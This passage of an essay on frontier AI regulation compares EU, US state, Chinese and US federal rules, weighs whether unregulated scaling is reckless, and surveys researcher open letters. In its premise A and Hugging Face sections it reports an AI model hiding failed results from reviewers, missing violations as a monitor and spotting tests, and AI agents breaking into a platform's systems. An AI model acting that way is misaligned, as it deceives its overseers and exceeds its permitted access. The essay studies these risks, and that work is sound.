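| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market |
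| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
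| China's generative AI measures | Public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment, registration of algorithms, control of content | Depends on the law broken | Regulators can suspend the service |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Company volunteers | Up to 30 days of government assessment before release | None | None |

### The European Union

The AI Act is the strictest of these laws for frontier developers. Pretraining, synthetic data production and fine-tuning all count towards the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results or number of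 users. This makes the Act less vulnerable than the American laws to the problem Kaplan exposed, but only if officials notice the model.

Once a model falls into the systemic-risk category, its developer must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company that disclosed an unacceptable danger but did nothing to reduce it would be breaking the law. But the Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Most of the detail is in a code of practice from July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

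These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that mainly sought to delay the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. It did not change the 10^25 presumption or the duties that follow from it. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold but, as Ansari notes, has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

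The Act is weakest on internal use. Its duties generally begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and its preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable how far this exemption covers a model used to design a commercial successor.

### California and New York

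California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

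The developer largely writes its own standard, but California can fine it for breaking that standard. This makes a voluntary commitment enforceable, with the drawback that vague promises are safer for the company than precise ones. California's fines are also small. A company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the EU Act, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

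California's SB 53 does better than the EU on internal models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. But the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that, the duties attached to frontier models don't cover them, even if the company is large enough to qualify. Starting by 1 January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

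The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. From 1 January 2027, the act instead requires developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, with oversight from an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

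### China

China regulates what AI services offer the public and has no compute threshold. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have applied since August 2023, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. In practice, this means getting official clearance before a public launch. Neither the EU nor any American state requires such clearance for a general-purpose model.

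But the clearance is mostly about content. Services must uphold "core socialist values", avoid material that endangers national security, and respect rules on personal data and copyright. A model could meet these requirements and still be good at designing its successor. The measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model used only internally. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks and better ethical standards, but it also sets no limit on scale.

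Chinese developers face a legal constraint on computing power from the United States, which has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, on terms it has changed several times. Of the rules discussed here, these controls come closest to limiting training compute. But they limit who can scale, and do not cap how much compute American companies can use.

### The US federal government

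President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a national compute threshold in the United States, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters able to do 10^20 operations a second, which is the capacity of the 100,000-chip cluster in the arithmetic above. The order did not limit training either, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari considers it a useful precedent because it showed that a government could run a compute-based reporting system.

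The current administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes a June 2026 order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order was a change of direction, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that it gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration finalised a testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore could not tell what the companies had agreed to or whether they were doing it.

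At the end of September, the White House issued another order, which renamed AI "super intelligence", and announced an accord with the industry. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) calls the accord a voluntary framework for self-regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, speaking at the launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

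Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override the state laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding the laws still required action by the courts or Congress.

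More recent proposals offer federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require audits of four leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

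The Senate's version goes further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on negotiations between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would be legally required to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who would run the tests.

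A bill on these terms would let the federal government block releases, a power that neither California nor New York has claimed. Somebody who accepts the third proposition, that governments should acquire the ability to slow or halt development, could see this as a step in that direction. But the power would not extend to stopping training, and a company could keep using a blocked model for its own research unless the final text prohibited it. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including California's requirement to report on internal use, depending on the wording. That requirement is the only provision in any of these laws written specifically for models that a company keeps to itself.

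## The argument that unregulated scaling is reckless

"Reckless" is a stronger word than "dangerous". An ambulance driver who goes through a red light is doing something dangerous, but most people wouldn't call it reckless. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 template for criminal law that many US states have drawn on, a person acts recklessly when he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation.

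Someone who should have noticed a risk but didn't is negligent rather than reckless. An ambulance driver who takes risks on the road isn't reckless, because getting a patient to hospital justifies them, but driving the same way to win a bet would be reckless.

The heads of several AI companies have said publicly that their technology could endanger humanity, so they can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. (An executive who sincerely thinks the risk is trivial would be at most negligent.) It is less clear whether they disregard the risk, because they also spend money on reducing it. But according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that AI companies have often left safeguards off the models they use internally.

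The rest of the charge depends on four premises:

- **A.** Capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to assure control.
- **B.** The possible harm is severe and hard to reverse.
- **C.** Competition stops any one developer from slowing down enough.
- **D.** The benefits of speed do not justify the risk.

A and B together make the risk substantial, and D makes it unjustifiable. Because of C, the developers can't be left to fix the problem themselves.

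### Premise A: control is falling behind

The best-known measure of growing capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time a human expert takes on each task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 50% chance on a 27-hour task and a 90% chance on a three-hour one.

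In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for one model on METR's older tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

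Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, objects that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. Across 228 tasks, difficulty for AI barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. The objection applies less to recent growth, because the relationship between human time and difficulty is close to linear for longer tasks.

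The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a more damaging criticism. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. One forecast put the time horizon, here the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, at 26.7 hours on 1 September. This was 133 times Naam's central estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about nine minutes). When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gaps shrank to 33-fold and 41-fold. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Critics have replied that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

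The gap is probably related to how companies train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. METR's tests are consistent with this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

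This is reassuring about how capable AI is, but not about whether developers can control it. Developers hope AI will speed up safety research along with their other work, but a large part of safety research is designing good evaluations, which takes judgment. If models are good at work with checkable answers and poor at judgment, automation could speed up capability research first.

There is some evidence that AI's contribution to research already speeds up AI development as a whole. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's research contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. However, METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

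Control has no measure equivalent to the time horizon, so "faster than" in premise A is a judgment, not a comparison of two measured rates. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute made this judgment in a letter dated 29 November, which the institute published as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". People who cite the letter often leave out the directors' uncertainty.

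*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of the evidence behind the letter. Anthropic said that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When acting as a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. A second reviewer would cut the 19% to about 4% if the two made independent errors, but two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same violations. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being tested. This weakens the evidence from good behaviour in tests, because the model might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

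The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had raised the same problem in February. It said models had become better at telling tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities. At a session on the report that month, covered in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio called the rise of AI agents a key emerging risk. Agents can work for long periods with passwords and internet access, which leaves people fewer chances to step in.

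### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own.

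The panel offers two interpretations of what happened. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The more worrying one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, it was capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing in its environment prevented it from doing so. He said all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system.

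These readings imply different responses. If the trouble was mostly poor security, better passwords and tighter network access would help a great deal. They would help less against an agent that understands the safeguards and plans around them, and the panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can do this.

People stopped the incident, but the panel concludes that this doesn't guarantee they can reliably control today's AI agents, let alone more capable ones. The panel doesn't predict severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. So the brief is good evidence that control can fail outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

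### Premise B: the harm is severe and hard to reverse

Some serious harms from AI are reversible. According to The Straits Times, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted a November cyberattack that took services at the work and pensions ministry offline. A government can restore services after an attack like this, but it can't undo a pandemic that somebody started with a model's help. A developer also can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have kept a copy.

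Loss of control is the most extreme case and the most disputed. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report said that expert opinion varied "greatly", with some experts considering it implausible, some likely, and others a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. (The passage appears in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, a repost of a *Guardian* article.) The 2026 edition, which predates the Hugging Face incident, said that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas.

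Security officials have taken the possibility of losing control of AI seriously without forecasting it. A member of the House of Lords quoted the AI Security Institute on "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" as a worst case, according to Westminster Brief. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, called autonomous systems that evade human control a potential future risk. He also warned of hype and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", according to the House of Lords Library.

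A risk can be substantial without being probable. A 1% chance of a bruise is trivial, but an engineer who opened a bridge with a 1% chance of collapse would rightly lose their licence. Sceptics object that a worst case has no agreed probability, and that anyone with enough imagination can make any technology sound catastrophic. They're right that severity alone doesn't make a risk substantial. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely even among researchers, so B is much better supported as a claim about how bad the harm could be than about how likely it is.

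### Premise C: no developer can slow down enough alone

Competition discourages a company from slowing down unless its rivals do too. But even without rivals, a company would have reason to take too much risk, because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can make $10 billion by skipping a year of safety work, and that a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion. On average, the company comes out ahead if skipping the work adds less than one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, but the world comes out ahead only if it adds less than a hundredth of a point.

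Commercial pressure can improve safety, however, because companies lose customers when their products fail. Makers of self-driving cars have learned that one bad accident can set them back years. This pressure works best when failures are frequent, visible and small enough for a company to learn from, and much less well against rare catastrophes or harm from models that never reach customers.

Competition also limits what outsiders can find out, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. They credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but say its access is under threat.

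Premise C also changes who the charge of recklessness applies to. If slowing down would hand the lead to a less careful rival, continuing may be a company's safer choice, and a court that considered "the actor's situation" might be lenient. Every company can make this argument, though most of them must be wrong about being the careful one. Governments that could make all the companies slow down together don't have this excuse.

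### Premise D: the benefits of speed do not justify the risk

The benefits could be very large. According to Business Standard (2026), the UN panel's July report describes AI as already speeding up drug and vaccine development, though it is unclear whether productivity gains will lead to broader growth.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 times what AI brings the world in a year, and that a one-year delay would lose a full year of benefits. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, because 1% of 100 is 1. In general, the break-even reduction is the cost of the delay divided by the cost of the catastrophe. Small changes to the assumptions make a big difference:

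| Change to the assumptions | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 1 percentage point |
| People keep using existing models, so the delay loses only a fifth of a year's benefits | 0.2 points |
| A catastrophe costs 10 years of benefits | 10 points |
| A catastrophe costs 10,000 years of benefits | 0.01 points |
| The delay lasts a week | 0.02 points |

A delay also can't remove more risk than there is, so under the original assumptions, someone who puts the total chance of catastrophe at 0.5% should reject the one-year delay, however well it works. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should accept the delay if it removes a tenth of the risk.

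A year's delay only postpones the danger unless someone learns how to control AI better in that time. It could also make things worse if some developers ignore it. Suppose the delay lowers the risk by two points if everybody complies, but raises it by one point if a careless developer continues and takes the lead. If the chance of full compliance is *q*, the expected reduction is 2*q* − (1 − *q*), which reaches the required one point only when *q* is at least two thirds. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the delay because one trusts verification more.

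The most serious objection to delay is that people will die while they wait. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion alive. If advanced AI would prevent 5% of these deaths, a one-year delay would mean 3 million more deaths. The delay would still save more people now alive than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe that killed everybody by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only about 0.75 percentage points. It would be lower still if future generations count.

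The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A patient might sensibly accept a high risk of dying in the operation, but would still wait a year if the surgeon was improving quickly. Bostrom favours moving fast towards the capability and then being ready to slow down in the final stages, which would require governments or companies to be able to do so.

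So premise D supports a precaution that causes little delay better than it supports a long halt. If turning on internal safeguards delays a company by a week, even a very small reduction in risk justifies it. Leaving these safeguards off, as Chan and Manning say companies have often done, is therefore a much clearer example of recklessness than scaling itself.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest alternative to this argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet. A new capability has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to get much out of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. If AI follows the same path, society will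 have time to notice problems and respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A very capable system can do little damage if people restrict its permissions, monitor it, and build in ways to shut it down. Engineers already do this with other systems they don't fully trust, and it doesn't require knowing how to give AI the right goals. They regard catastrophic misalignment (an AI system causing disaster by pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) as a speculative risk, meaning we don't know whether the true risk is above zero. They would reduce the uncertainty through research and make society more resilient before considering drastic limits.

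The Hugging Face incident partly supports them, since the panel first read it as a failure of ordinary security. But Anthropic's figures fit poorly with their claim that adoption is slow. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is much faster than factories' adoption of electricity. AI companies can adopt their own tools without waiting for customers, regulators or new buildings, and automated AI research happens inside these companies. The theory may well be right about hospitals and banks but wrong about AI developers.

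Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their view in a follow-up guide in September 2025, writing that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. That November they published a list of points on which they agreed with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that governments should build the capacity to track what the industry is doing, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They also agreed that AI much more capable than today's would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was unsurprised by METR's November 2026 finding that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that he said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

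### Denying the risk and denying the remedy

Some critics think the danger is small. Others accept that it may be large but think the proposed cure is worse. A survey or a debate can easily count both as opponents of regulation, though they would accept quite different laws:

| Objection | What it denies | What a critic could still support |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks exaggerate real-world ability | The risk, or at least how soon it arrives | Publication of data on real use |
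| Adoption is slow and ordinary controls work | Most of the catastrophic risk | Security standards, audits, incident reporting |
| Delay costs lives | The remedy, where it slows useful work | Quick testing, and the ability to slow down later |
| Licensing concentrates power | The remedy | Disclosure rules, protection for whistleblowers |
| The evidence is not in | The remedy for now | Rules that make companies produce evidence |

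Licensing could concentrate power in two ways. It favours large companies, because they can spread the cost of compliance. A $20 million bill is 0.04% of a $50 billion annual turnover but 40% of a $50 million one. Licensing also lets officials decide who may build the technology, and a government could use this to reward its friends. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a world with only a few permitted models would be brittle, because one flaw could affect everyone.

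Lawmakers can reduce the first problem by exempting small developers, as California does for most of its duties, though a small company could still build a dangerous model if algorithms become efficient enough. They have no equally simple fix for the second. But leaving scaling unregulated doesn't spread power widely, since only a few companies can afford frontier training runs. The choice is partly about whether to leave power with those companies or give governments more control over them, and a sensible person could fear either more.

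Early rules can focus attention on the wrong measurement, and they're hard to remove once companies and regulators have built their work around them. Critics who want to wait for evidence have a good recent example in the threshold of 10^26 operations. Lawmakers wrote it into statutes, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models later turned out to fall below it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) warns that the clear evidence governments need to regulate AI well may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. The panel does not recommend policies, and its warning does not establish how long governments should wait. The warning would also be a poor argument if it could justify any rule against any imagined danger.

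Some of the evidence that critics want before accepting limits on scaling already exists, but AI companies hold it, and outsiders such as METR and the AI Security Institute see it only on the companies' terms. These critics therefore have a strong reason to support binding rules on disclosure and access now.

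## What researchers and AI company employees have signed

Most of the evidence that researchers agree about frontier AI comes from joint statements. Since March 2023, many of the same people have signed texts ranging from one sentence about extinction to a demand for a prohibition, so the number of signatures means little without knowing what each text says.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

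On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI developers to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If developers did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also asked for new regulators, audits and liability for harm. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did.

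The letter supports the first four propositions, though it called for only a temporary pause. As a measure of opinion, it had some of the same problems as the Oregon Petition. Anyone could sign through a web form, and the early list included false entries for Xi Jinping and for Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who disagreed with the letter. No major developer paused. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared, and he continued building it after signing.

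The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, asked for much less in its 22-word statement of 30 May 2023. It said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton (who did much of the early work on neural networks), and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The statement was short so that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. It is very good evidence that leading researchers and the chief executives of leading companies accepted the first proposition in 2023, but it provides no evidence about whether they accepted the other four.

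### The *Science* paper and the Chinese-Western dialogues

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 *Science* paper with 25 authors, is much more specific. It calls on governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, restrict what those systems may do on their own, and halt development if worrying capabilities appear. It clearly supports the second and third propositions, but not the fourth, because it would halt development only in response to what a system turned out to be able to do.

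The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are invitation-only meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should, for example, copy or improve itself without human approval, or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* leaves it to developers "to convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". It also asks developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

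The Beijing participants wanted governments to register large training runs and to make international agreements with enforcement mechanisms, so they supported both the second and fifth propositions. Their statement is the best evidence that agreement on limits extends to senior Chinese scientists. But none of them could commit the Chinese government.

Bengio and Russell put their names to all four of these texts, and later to the red lines call and the superintelligence statement. Treating the six texts as independent evidence would count both men's views six times.

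### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The signatories urged governments to agree on international red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have now signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

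The organisers invited only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" and reviewed every submission before publishing it, so the names are reliable but the signatories are not a representative sample. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, which is unusual for a company that trains large models.

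The call supports the fifth proposition, but its relevance to scaling is less clear. The organisers don't endorse particular red lines, but their examples include keeping nuclear launch decisions away from AI, banning AI-generated child abuse material, and prohibiting systems that humans can't shut down. A government could accept the first two without limiting the development of more capable models. Only a few of the examples, such as a ban on systems that can improve themselves without permission, would constrain what the leading companies are trying to build.

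By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement. At the Human Rights Council in September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still calling for red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that countries should be "working toward a multilateral framework for AI risk management", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted a framework within a year. A framework agreed at the end of that period would come almost a year after the red lines deadline.

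The organisers had also described a more modest outcome for 2026, in which a group of willing states or a General Assembly resolution would start treaty negotiations. That would have been much easier to achieve, but it would not itself have produced an agreement.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done "safely and controllably". More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

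This is the main statement in favour of the fourth proposition, but it is narrower than the 2023 pause letter. A company could train a model ten times larger than any before it without breaking the prohibition, as long as nobody expected the model to be superintelligent. The signatories also did not say who would decide whether the scientists had reached a consensus. The prohibition might last indefinitely if consensus required 97% of AI researchers to agree, but it might end quite soon if a simple majority were enough.

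The institute let the public sign, so the total includes a few hundred experts and a very large number of other people. The breadth of the coalition is more informative than its size. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, drew a similarly unusual mix of endorsers the following March, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. The two lists don't show what most researchers think, but they do show that support isn't confined to one political party.

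### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. They want the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories ask one government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, which is only part of what companies scale. They don't ask it to regulate anyone, and they don't say who should use the tools or when. They argue that society "may need the option to buy time" and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

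The statement therefore supports the first proposition and, with some interpretation, the third. Companies could conceivably control the tools themselves, but it is hard to see how an international scheme would work without governments. The statement contains no binding rule, slowdown or treaty.

Some news organisations reported a much stronger demand than the letter made. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, opened with the claim that staff had urged the government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) made the same mistake in its headline. Other reports were accurate. Stan (2026) wrote in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter was not a call to stop, and Nolan (2026) explained in *More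 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary".

The error is understandable, because some signatories do want a slowdown. Their personal comments are in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the day of publication. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding oversight now, which is the second proposition.

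But other signatories were much more cautious about pacing. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called it "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and said "we may never need it". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, signed partly because he feared that a mechanism invented during a crisis would concentrate power.

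Only 70 of the 1,134 people on that copy of the list left a comment, so the comments can't reliably be used to estimate the share who want a slowdown. The comments do show that the statement is an overlapping consensus in the sense described earlier. Gao and Moore want the same tools, but they would probably disagree about whether to use them tomorrow.

The wording has drawn criticism for making this possible. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the statement played down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would look bad if they began by praising better commutes. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes Soares in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He agreed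 that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was reasonable to accept in order to get so many senior people to sign.

### How many employees signed

The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on the day of publication to 1,171 soon afterwards, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) recorded 1,324 by 2 August. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described the signatories as verified. The first 1,134 included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

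Unlike most open letters, this one has a rough denominator. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, divided the signatures by each company's number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

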